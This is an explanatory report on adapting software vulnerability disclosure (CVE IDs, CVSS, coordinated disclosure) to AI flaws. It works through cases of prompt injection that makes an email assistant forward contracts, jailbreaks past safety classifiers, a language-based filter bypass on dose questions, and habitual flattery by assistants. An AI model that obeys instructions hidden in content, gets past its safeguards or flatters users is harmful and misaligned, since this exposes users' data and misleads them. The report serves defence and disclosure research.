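# Using software vulnerability disclosure as a model for tracking and measuring AI flaws

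## How software vulnerabilities are reported, named and fixed

In vulnerability disclosure, people who find a security weakness in software report it to the software's maker and later to the public. Over roughly three decades, the security industry has built private channels for reports, public numbers for individual weaknesses, a severity scale, deadlines for publication and databases that anyone can search. Outsiders are also the first to discover some AI failures, and several groups now want to handle them in a similar way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting AI failures and presents a common reporting form, developed with help from some of the organisations that run software vulnerability disclosure.

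The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public numbering of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality concerns who can read data, integrity who can change it, and availability whether the system works when its users need it. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy, written or unwritten.

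### From a quarrel to a procedure

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In the early years, private reports often produced no fix. Software makers, known as vendors, could leave a report unaddressed for months without their customers knowing. Many researchers concluded that only publicity would make vendors act, and from 1993 they posted technical details, sometimes with working attack code, to Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers might well know about a vulnerability already and that secrecy mainly protected the vendor's reputation. Vendors replied that a public post immediately gave the details to every other attacker, before a fix existed.

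Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a repair, and publication follows after an agreed or announced period, the length of which is still disputed. The threat of publication pushes the vendor to keep working, and the delay denies attackers a head start. Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing vulnerabilities internally. The argument over disclosure continues. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls disclosure a "wicked problem" for which no formula minimises the harm, and the CVE Program does not require participating organisations to follow any particular disclosure policy.

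### One vulnerability, step by step

In an invented but typical case, a company sells a file-sharing program that asks for a password on its web page, but not when someone opens a file's download address directly. A security researcher notices that she can download a file without logging in.

The finder confirms the effect on her own installation, to avoid reading strangers' files, and writes down the program's version and the steps that reproduce the problem. Then she looks for a way to reach the vendor. Some companies publish a contact address and a policy in a standard file named security.txt on their websites. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two fuller arrangements. A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out what outsiders may report and how, and can offer them recognition and some protection from legal action. A bug bounty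 also pays them. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that bounties bring vendors more reports, often for less money than internal security work.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Coordinators also help when the researcher and vendor disagree, or when many companies' products contain the same faulty component. In that last case, someone must make sure that every company receives the report and that none publishes while others are still exposed. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as more parties join and as the secrecy lasts longer.

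Next the vendor tries to confirm the report. An analyst follows the researcher's steps, checks that the problem is new and decides how urgent it is compared with the rest of the queue. Many reports fail at this stage because they leave out details the analyst needs to reproduce the problem. In the studies that Piao and colleagues review, finders complain of slow replies, thin feedback and disputes over severity. CERT/CC advises vendors to presume that anyone who has taken the trouble to report a problem means well.

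Once the vendor accepts that the vulnerability is real, it can be given a CVE ID, its public number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. From 1999 to 2016 the American non-profit MITRE issued every CVE ID itself, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Services Workshop* (2022). The programme then spread the work among CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign IDs within a set scope. Many CNAs are vendors that number the vulnerabilities in their own products. These vendors get the first chance to assign an ID and can have it ready on the day of publication. The ID also helps the researcher and everyone else, because it refers to the same vulnerability in every advisory and scanning tool.

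The CVE Program gives the responsible CNA a right of first refusal over numbering a vulnerability but no veto, which makes it harder for a vendor to hide a vulnerability by refusing to number it. If the vulnerability is already public and the CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation (a "Root") must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must have another CNA assign a number within a further 72 hours. If the vulnerability is still private and the vendor denies it, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure. Under a clause new in the August 2026 rules, a CNA loses its right of first refusal unless it offers some way to request a number without agreeing to terms that restrict publication.

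The CNA also has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. It counts them separately if the vendor could fix each one independently of the others. Two products that contain the same vulnerable code share one CVE ID, but if two companies have made the same mistake separately, each company's vulnerability normally gets its own ID.

The vendor, and often the finder too, then estimates severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attack works and what it damages, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. In the file-sharing case the attack works over the internet, is simple, needs no account and needs no action by a victim. Version 3.1 of CVSS gives each of those answers a weight and multiplies them:

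8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The attacker can read everything but cannot change files or shut the service down, which contributes 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60 to the score. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which counts as "high". If the attacker first needed an ordinary user account, one of the weights would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score would drop to 6.5. This basic score does not account for how many people run the program, one of several limits for which practitioners criticise CVSS.

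Meanwhile, the vendor's engineers write the patch, which in this example adds a password check to the download address, and the researcher may test it before release. CNAs should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix exists.

On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch and publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the problem, the affected versions and the remedy. The researcher can publish her own account and take credit. The CNA must add the CVE record to the public list within 72 hours of disclosing the number, though the programme recommends doing so within 24. The record must describe the vulnerability in prose, give its type or cause, and name at least one affected product. It must also link to another public source, so an advisory or something like it must exist by the time the record appears.

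The companies that run the program, which CERT/CC calls deployers, are not protected until they install the patch, and attackers can study the advisory too. CERT/CC counts deployment as the last phase of the process and uses a separate term, vulnerability management, for the deployers' own work once a vulnerability is public. The gap between patch and installation closes when the vendor runs the software on its own servers, because the vendor is then also the deployer. CVE records for such products carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

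### The lists around the number

That story directly or indirectly involves five tools, which are easy to confuse because most security products show their contents side by side.

| Tool | Who maintains it | What it supplies | In the file-sharing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | The CVE Program, through its CNAs | A number and a short record for one vulnerability | CVE-1900-12345 (the prefix "CVE-1900-" is reserved for examples) |
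| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | MITRE | A catalogue of types of mistake | CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function |
| CVSS | FIRST, an association of incident-response teams | A method for scoring severity | 7.5 |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | NIST, the US standards institute | Scores and product lists added to CVE records | A list of affected versions that scanning tools can read |
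| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | A list of vulnerabilities that attackers are using | No entry unless evidence of real attacks appears |

A CVE ID identifies a vulnerability but does not indicate its severity. The CVE Program does not require a severity score in a record, and MITRE describes CVSS information as helpful but optional in its instructions for requesting an ID. The NVD has done most of the scoring, and for years its staff aimed to add a score and a product list to every CVE record.

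NIST has had to give up adding detail to every CVE record. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). It processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to three groups, which SC Media lists as vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, those that affect federal government software and those in software classed as critical. Other records stay in the database without a promise of further detail. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one. The CNA is often the vendor, so the public will more often have only the vendor's own severity score.

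Raw counts from these lists also need careful interpretation. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) reports 20,293 new CVE records from January to April 2026, 46% above a forecast made in February. GitHub, the code-hosting company, published 4,313 of them, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly because it was assigning CVE IDs to older advisories that had carried only GitHub's own numbers. That part of the rise comes from better record-keeping and is weak evidence that software became less secure.

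### Flaw, vulnerability, behavioural flaw and incident

AI needs a wider vocabulary because many problems with models involve no attacker. A hypothetical assistant that reads a company's e-mail and drafts replies can illustrate each term.

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Longpre and colleagues use nearly this definition. It closely resembles the second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, but covers safety and other harms as well as security. If a company has told its AI assistant never to give medical advice and the assistant recommends a drug dose to a customer who asks, the assistant has a flaw.

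A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to break confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's contracts, and an AI assistant forwards them. This technique is called prompt injection, and the flaw that allows it is a vulnerability in the ordinary software sense because exploiting it breaks confidentiality. Some writing on AI uses the word more loosely. Longpre and colleagues, for example, define a vulnerability as any set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that security professionals favour the term.

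A behavioural flaw is a problem in how a model tends to respond, and it does not require an attacker. For example, an assistant might praise every weak proposal its user drafts. This flaw would not normally receive a CVE ID, because the CVE Program's rules say that CNAs should not treat a condition without security impact as a vulnerability. However, the rules also bar CNAs from rejecting a case merely because it concerns AI, so the contract-stealing message is at least eligible.

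An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. The weakness to hidden text may exist for a year without an incident. An incident occurs when a stranger sends a message containing hidden text and a contract leaves the company as a result.

### What AI might borrow

Three parts of the software practice look most useful to people outside AI companies. One is the identifier, a shared number for each flaw. It would let them tell whether two researchers are describing the same problem, which products it affects, and whether a flaw that a developer declared fixed has come back in a later model.

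A disclosure window is the time between the private report of a flaw and its publication. Once a window is announced, the developer no longer has sole control over when the flaw becomes public. When the window ends, outsiders learn that the flaw exists and can see how far the repair has progressed.

The last is the fix-time statistic, or time-to-remediate, which is the time from the report of a flaw to its closure under a stated rule for what counts as closed. It would let outsiders compare developers and see whether any of them is fixing flaws faster than before. It requires both dates, but even for software, a CVE record is not required to include the date the vendor received the report. Anyone measuring fix time has to find that date in an advisory, the finder's own account or figures the vendor chooses to release.

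## Deciding whether an AI flaw can be handled like a software bug

The missing password check in the file-sharing program was easy to handle because the case met six conditions. The company had promised that only logged-in users could read files, and the program let others read them. Anyone who followed the researcher's steps saw the same result. The mistake was in particular versions of one program, and one company owned that program. Changing a few lines of code fixed the mistake without breaking anything else, and customers could install the new version. Many software vulnerabilities fail one of these conditions, but the usual procedure is based on the assumption that most of them hold.

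AI flaws often can't be handled like software bugs because of how engineers make a model. Engineers write the code that runs the training, but the model's behaviour comes from its parameters, often billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit data. Nobody wrote a line of code that makes the model flatter people or obey a stranger's e-mail, so engineers can't fix these flaws by deleting one.

### Where a trained model can fall short

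Something is a flaw only if it violates a property the system was supposed to have. In software security, that property is usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. For an AI model, it may be a limit on how often the model makes errors. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE IDs. One of their examples was a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories. They suggested that its acceptable rates of false alarms and misses could serve as a security policy, which an attacker would violate by supplying inputs that are rare in ordinary use. They also warned that security analysts can find such policies difficult to reason about. Whether something is a vulnerability also depends on how the system is used. For example, stickers on stop signs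 did not create a vulnerability in any machine-learning system until self-driving cars appeared.

An analyst must also be able to reproduce the failure. Chat assistants usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others. An analyst who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A useful report therefore includes the prompt, the number of attempts and the number of harmful answers.

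An attack that works in a laboratory may fail in practice. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that laboratory attacks often ignore obstacles such as changing light, noisy transmission and redundant sensors, and recommends that disclosures include working demonstrations more often. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that vulnerabilities can also be short-lived where an organisation keeps retraining its model on new data. By the time the vendor's analyst checks a report, the model may be different from the one that failed.

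The procedure next requires a defect with clear boundaries, so that a public record can name the affected products. Spring and colleagues distinguish between vulnerabilities in the configuration of one installation, the code of one product, a protocol that many products follow, and an underlying algorithm. Products that depend on a faulty protocol or algorithm generally inherit the fault. In 2020, CERT/CC published a note about an algorithm-level fault, warning that attackers can force wrong answers from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters. A notice that broad covers an enormous number of products without naming any of them.

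A single trained model looks more like a product, because it has a version and can stay in use for years. Spring and colleagues describe a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used models for detecting people in images. The boundaries of those models were still unclear, because developers had rebuilt them in several programming frameworks and built others from them. Someone would have to work out which of these versions the T-shirt also fooled.

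Handling an AI flaw like a software bug requires an owner who can act on the report. When cryptographers broke MD5, an algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files, a standards body was responsible for its specification, but no such body maintains gradient descent. Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who first described gradient descent as the "vendor", but found this a poor fit.

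Ownership is also unclear when a company builds its product on another company's model. Piao and colleagues point out that an outsider may see only the product and not know which model it uses. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could spread to dozens of products and services built on the same technology. Telling all the owners does not guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and Anderson had earlier reported a text-encoding attack that worked on several companies' language systems but received little response, and most of the providers made no fix at the time.

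The owner must then be able to remove the defect without breaking much else. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to exploit or less damaging. They wrote that for most attacks on models, nobody knew which lines of code to change or which algorithm to use instead. They also judged that every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every model would be released with open vulnerabilities.

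Retraining can count as a fix. Apple closed CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in its Face ID login system, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", though it released no details. But the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour, so training that suppresses one response can alter others. A filter in front of the model avoids that problem but will also block some legitimate requests.

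Finally, the change has to reach the people who use the system. This is easy when the developer hosts the model, as with other hosted software. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can publish a better version but cannot alter the copies people already have. Companies running those copies may not realise they need to act. Spring and colleagues expected that no simple scan would detect vulnerable algorithms on a company's systems, and that sellers would rarely reveal which ones their products contain.

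### Four flaws against the six conditions

Some AI flaws meet all six conditions and others meet only one or two without reservation.

| Condition | Code that runs when a model file is loaded | Prompt injection that leaks data | Broad jailbreak | Habitual flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violates a stated property | Yes, integrity | Yes, confidentiality | Yes, the developer's usage policy, but often no security property | Only if the developer has set a standard for honesty or tone |
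| Others can reproduce it | Yes, every time | Yes, as a success rate | Yes, as a success rate over many kinds of request | Only as an average over many conversations |
| Sits in a bounded thing | Yes, the loading software or the file | Partly: it involves the product, its model and its tools | Often not: the technique may work on other developers' models | Partly: one model version, but throughout its behaviour |
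| Has an owner | Yes | Yes, though the product's vendor may not control the model | Each developer owns its model, and nobody owns the technique | Yes, the developer |
| A change removes it without much damage | Yes | A change to the product can stop the leak but leaves the weakness | For a known technique, at some cost; not for jailbreaks in general | Retraining may reduce it and alter other behaviour |
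| The change reaches users | Once they update | At once, if the vendor hosts the product | At once for hosted models, not for copies of open-weight models | As for jailbreaks |

Some model file formats can hold program instructions alongside the parameters. An application that opens such a file may run those instructions, which lets whoever supplied the file take control of the computer. This flaw doesn't depend on the model's learned behaviour. The maintainers of the loading software can stop it from running embedded instructions, although some older files may then fail to open. Spring and colleagues found that the existing procedure handles coding errors in machine-learning software, and cite a memory error in Google's TensorFlow library that received the number CVE-2018-10055.

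The e-mail assistant that forwards contracts to a stranger is a harder case. The result is plainly a breach of confidentiality, and the vendor can easily block this route without changing the model, by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends attachments to unfamiliar addresses. But the model will still tend to follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, and another tool connected to the assistant may give it another way to send the contracts. In Spring and colleagues' terms, the vendor has mitigated the weakness. If the report was about contracts leaving the company, the vendor can close it once a test shows that they no longer do, but if it was about the model following strangers' instructions, it should stay open.

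Vendors do repair products in cases like this. Cursor, which makes an AI programming assistant, had a disclosure policy that did not mention AI vulnerabilities when Piao and colleagues examined it. The company had still patched a vulnerability in which prompt injection caused the assistant to run an attacker's code.

A broad jailbreak gets a model to answer many kinds of requests it should refuse. Usually no data leaks and no other customer is directly harmed, so the rule violated is the developer's own policy on harmful help. Developers can counter a particular technique. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a practitioner's blog post from 2026, describes how Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen conversations after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards of its Fable 5 model. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases,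 a result verified by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

The same episode illustrates two other difficulties. The behaviour was not confined to the product in the report, since Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could reproduce the demonstrations that had caused alarm. The stricter screening also interfered with legitimate use. When the blog's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier moved him to an older model.

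Habitual flattery differs from the other three because it needs no attacker and one conversation is weak evidence of it. An assistant that praises a weak business plan may have misjudged the plan, or the user may have asked for encouragement. To demonstrate a habit, a tester would have to submit many pieces of work that competent people have already judged and compare the assistant's verdicts with theirs. Someone must also decide how much praise is too much, and few developers publish a threshold.

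Yet flattery meets two of the conditions more easily than a jailbreak does. The developer clearly owns its model's behaviour, and it can withdraw a hosted version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering. But no boundary separates flattery as a defect from ordinary politeness. Spring and colleagues left fairness and similar qualities out of their study because people do not usually treat them as security questions.

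### Vassilev's limit on guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev gives a mathematical reason to doubt that anyone will ever fix jailbreaks as a class. The argument extends a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that a consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of these statements as a new rule still leaves others unprovable.

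Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which concerns the limited information in any fixed set of rules. In the argument, guardrails are the rules, and prompts are the statements the rules must judge. Vassilev told NIST that, by this argument, a developer can never write enough guardrails to withstand every hostile prompt.

The result depends on how the problem is set up. The preprint by Vassilev (2025) defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, and a secure system as one that attackers cannot force out of that behaviour. A system that refused everything would be safe from every prompt, but it would not count as aligned because it would also block acceptable ones. The setup also assumes that the guardrails are finite and fixed, that the attacker adapts, and that a single successful prompt counts as a failure.

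The argument also depends on there being unlimited possible prompts. Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the number is finite, and a complete list of forbidden prompts could exist in principle. But nobody could write or store such a list, so the practical difficulty comes as much from the enormous variety of language as from Gödel.

The proof implies that some successful prompt always exists, but it gives no method for finding it and no estimate of how long a search would take or how much harm the answer would do. It also doesn't imply that any particular jailbreak must remain open after someone reports it. Similarly, makers of large programs rarely claim to have removed every bug, but they still fix the ones people find. Resilient Cyber goes further than the proof when it treats the matter as settled and tells readers to accept jailbreaks as permanent.

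Much of Vassilev's advice follows the software routine. He recommends that testers search constantly for new attacks, and that developers keep updating the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Limits on what a system can do are especially useful because they work even when a bad prompt goes unrecognised. For example, if an assistant has no means of sending data outside the company, no prompt can make it send a contract to a stranger.

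### One procedure or separate rules

Some researchers conclude that AI needs its own disclosure rules. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, describe the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing or addressing algorithmic flaws. They argue that these flaws present distinct challenges, and they use "flaw" to cover more than security vulnerabilities. On this view, a procedure that requires a security breach, a reliable demonstration and a patch will exclude many serious problems before anyone examines them. In the policy that Piao and colleagues studied, OpenAI gave a related reason for excluding model safety issues from its bug bounty, writing that they are not standalone vulnerabilities it can fix directly.

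Many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities within a set time, and in practice "known" often means "has a CVE ID". Spring and colleagues reported that US civilian agencies interpreted "known" in roughly this way in 2020. Assigning a CVE ID to a weakness that nobody can remove would therefore give staff a duty they could not carry out. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns of the opposite danger, that developers who cannot fully patch a vulnerability may become more willing to leave systems online with known weaknesses.

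Piao and colleagues, on the other side, focus on the result of an attack. They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. If either one exposes customers' data, the customers suffer the same loss, and the company has the same reason to pay for the report and stop the leak. Grotto and Dempsey (2021), in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, also favour applying existing policies. They argue that many organisations adopting AI are unaware of its vulnerabilities, and that the ordinary process would draw attention to them.

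Spring and colleagues tested the gradient-descent note against each clause of the CVE Program's rules at the time and concluded that it qualified for a CVE ID. A single ID would have covered every affected product, because no secure way of using the method was known. Several of CERT/CC's own analysts disagreed, and the paper left the question open. The analysts thought the problem belonged in a catalogue of weakness types because it had no owner and no complete fix, and because not every model trained this way is exposed to attackers.

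CERT/CC's later experience gives some support to both positions. Its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, based on a study in 2014 and 2015. CERT/CC has since recognised that many of the same problems occur in AI, which suggests that disclosure has adapted to unfamiliar technology before. But Piao and colleagues, citing CERT/CC's 2024 account of its lessons from AI cases, say that probabilistic behaviour makes vulnerabilities harder to classify, report and repair. Researchers at CERT/CC's parent institute also decided in 2023 that AI urgently required a dedicated team to work out response tactics and coordinate action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

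Separating the decision to accept a report from the decision to close it resolves much of the disagreement. The argument from results is a convincing reason to accept reports. A company that learns its assistant is leaking contracts should not reject the report because the cause is statistical. But the argument is little help in deciding when to close a report if the only available repair is to the model's learned behaviour, and it does not cover flattery, where nothing leaks. For those flaws, a developer needs to state in advance what improvement it will count as a repair and how it will measure that improvement.

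### What vendors accept in practice

In their disclosure policies, companies have already had to take a position on whether an AI flaw can be handled like a software bug. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors, drawn from product lists in nine categories kept by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the vendor's own site. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The data run to August 2025, so they don't include any later policy changes.

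Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that could be found, including two companies that may have closed. Only 8% of the companies that provide generative models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, which is 18% of the full sample and 29% of the 168 vendors that had a channel.

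In the paper's other classification, 46 vendors clarify how to report AI problems and 7 refuse such reports, for a total of 53 that address AI. This differs slightly from the count above, but not enough to change the overall picture.

The figures on what vendors accept are based on much less data. Piao and colleagues counted 140 places where a policy put a type of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
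|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the policies that mention the flaw. Three policies accept jailbreaks, which is 27% of the 11 that mention them but only about 1% of all the vendors in the study. The paper gives two percentages for harmful output (45% and 42%) and two for hallucination (17% and 14%). The counts match 45% and 14%.

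The counts are small enough that one or two new policies could change a row considerably, but the broad pattern is more reliable. When a policy described a flaw by the security goal it defeats, such as control over who can read data, the flaw was in scope in 29 of 32 mentions, compared with 25 of 50 for flaws in what a model writes or reveals in conversation. Most vendors therefore seem closer to the view that results matter more than mechanisms, at least where the result is a conventional security breach. Bounty prices also suggest this, since 20 of the 33 programmes that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities used the same price list as for any other vulnerability.

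Vendors' reasons for exclusions match several of the six conditions. Seven vendors said that the system was behaving as expected, which amounts to denying that it violated any property. Eight cited too little demonstrable impact, five cited failures that researchers could not reproduce reliably, and two said that they could not patch the problem. Google said that it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to mitigate fully.

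A policy's omissions are harder to interpret. Cursor's fix shows that a vendor may accept reports of flaws its policy doesn't mention. The study also could not examine private bounty programmes or internal testing.

The table has no row for flattery. The nearest evidence concerns false, toxic or discriminatory content. Piao and colleagues found that such content accounted for 41% of about 320 publicly reported incidents involving the vendors, yet only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of it as vulnerabilities. The incident data come largely from the press and probably over-represent problems that are easy to notice, so the true gap may be smaller. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed people to a separate form, address or team for AI problems that their bug programmes did not cover, and paid nothing for these reports.

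## Reporting a flaw found by an outsider

People who find a flaw in someone else's model usually have a few conversations in which it failed and little idea why. The developer has the logs and can change the system, but doesn't know what the finder did. A good report lets the developer reproduce the failure and judge how serious it is.

In an invented case, a pharmacist in Cardiff uses a chat assistant called Larch. Its developer promises in the published documentation that Larch won't work out medicine doses for individual children. Larch refuses when she asks for one in English, but when she asks the same question in Welsh, it gives her a dose that is too high.

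A single wrong answer might be due to chance. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of an easy way around the filter is far more valuable than a report of one missed message. The pharmacist therefore writes 50 questions that a parent might ask and asks Larch each one once in English and once in Welsh, starting a new conversation each time. She types them by hand because Larch's terms of service forbid automated data collection. Larch gives a dose in answer to 1 of the English questions and 31 of the Welsh ones. Nine of the Welsh doses exceed the maximum in her hospital's reference book.

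### What goes into the report

| Item | What the pharmacist writes | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Larch 3.2, according to the settings menu | To test the same model, and to check later versions for the same flaw |
| Access route | The free website | Filters and built-in instructions can differ between the website, the phone app and other companies' products |
| Settings | Defaults, web search off, location United Kingdom | To recreate the conditions and see which country's laws apply |
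| Time | Dates and times, with links to the conversations | To find the conversations in its logs |
| Prompts and answers | All 100, including the refusals | To repeat the test and check that she hasn't picked out the failures |
| Success rate (how often a prompt gets an answer it shouldn't) | 31 of 50 in Welsh, 1 of 50 in English | To judge how common the problem is and, later, whether a repair works |
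| Policy violated | The sentence about children's doses in Larch's documentation | To decide whether this is a flaw at all |
| Likely harm | A parent could give a child too much medicine; she knows of no such case | To decide how urgent the report is and which team should take it |
| Other systems affected | Alder, another developer's assistant, gave a dose in 6 of 10 Welsh tests; a pharmacy chain's app seems to use Larch | To warn customers and see who else needs the report |
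| Publication | Nothing yet; she hopes to give a conference talk | To know how soon other people could learn of the flaw |

A model's name is rarely enough to identify the system that has the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that "Claude", for example, covers several model families, versions and modes. People can reach these through a website, other companies' products, or an API, which lets other programs use the model. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

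In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas took part in a public trial of flaw reporting. They tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says that the vendor's team discovered, while handling the reports, that the filter was set to be more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Participants couldn't see this arrangement, so they might have blamed OLMo's training for a weakness in how the organisers had connected the two.

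The trial's software also recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could support a claim by showing only the failures. The pharmacist has no such record, so she sends the refusals too. She got a dose in 31 of 50 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 48% to 74% for questions like hers. Whether a given rate is high enough depends on who receives the report.

She offers no theory about the cause. Some academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that outsiders can tell whether training data or hidden instructions produced a flaw in a closed system. They also wanted separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society, since flattery or subtle misinformation may do little damage in one conversation but a lot across all of a model's users. Organisations that receive reports said they need to know about publication plans to decide what to handle first, but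 only the CERT/CC and Google forms collected them.

### From report to repair

Cattell and colleagues proposed a procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure for judging reports like this one. The CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, the developer publishes a detailed model card describing a system's purpose and limits, and outsiders report behaviour that contradicts it. The same answer can therefore be a flaw in one system and acceptable in another. In one of the paper's examples, the maker of a malware detector promises its larger customers a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.1. A customer whose detector misses a quarter of malicious files could use its own records to argue that the product does not meet the promised miss rate.

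The developer first checks whether the prompts and answers support the claim, and then whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. It can reject the report or ask for better data. A finder who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, much as a Root settles disputes in the CVE Program. The panel could also examine confidential evidence that the developer won't show the finder. Cattell and colleagues don't want the developer to make the final decision, especially when nobody else can verify the flaw.

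The analyst who opens the pharmacist's report at first replies that every assistant makes occasional mistakes. The pharmacist points to the gap between 31 and 1, and to the promise in the documentation. The analyst then repeats the Welsh questions, gets a dose 29 times and accepts the report without an appeal. According to Larch's logs, a filter stops dose questions before they reach the model, but often fails to recognise them in Welsh.

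The developer tells the pharmacist that it will close the report once Larch answers fewer than 10% of new Welsh questions with a dose. It uses new questions because a filter tuned to her wording could pass her test and still fail for other parents. After the engineers retrain the filter, Larch answers 2 of her questions and 3 of 50 new ones with a dose. The developer closes the report, sends her the results and keeps both sets of questions for testing later versions. Cattell and colleagues recommend such repeat tests because a flaw can return when a developer updates its model.

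One obvious weakness of the procedure is that the developer writes the model card. If Larch's documentation had not mentioned children's doses, the pharmacist would have had no promise to cite. Cattell and colleagues considered the card for one of Mistral's models too sparse for their procedure, while Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive. They would also let developers exclude known problems that they can't or don't intend to fix within a year. To limit developers' control over scope, they propose including any use of a model once that use becomes common, whatever the developer originally intended, but they don't specify how many users make a use common. The panel could also recommend publishing a serious problem that remains out of scope.

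In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written before the DEF CON trial tested part of the process, Cattell called it "untested". Participants filed 200 reports in two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. At first participants were unfamiliar with building a body of evidence for a flaw, but by the end several were writing good reports. This is encouraging for newcomers like the pharmacist, though participants had help in person that a web form can't provide. The organisers had also deliberately made claims about OLMo that it couldn't meet, which gave participants plenty to disprove. The trial was a weaker test of independent judgement, because people responsible for OLMo's safety sat on the panel that judged the reports, though ombudspeople helped participants make their case.

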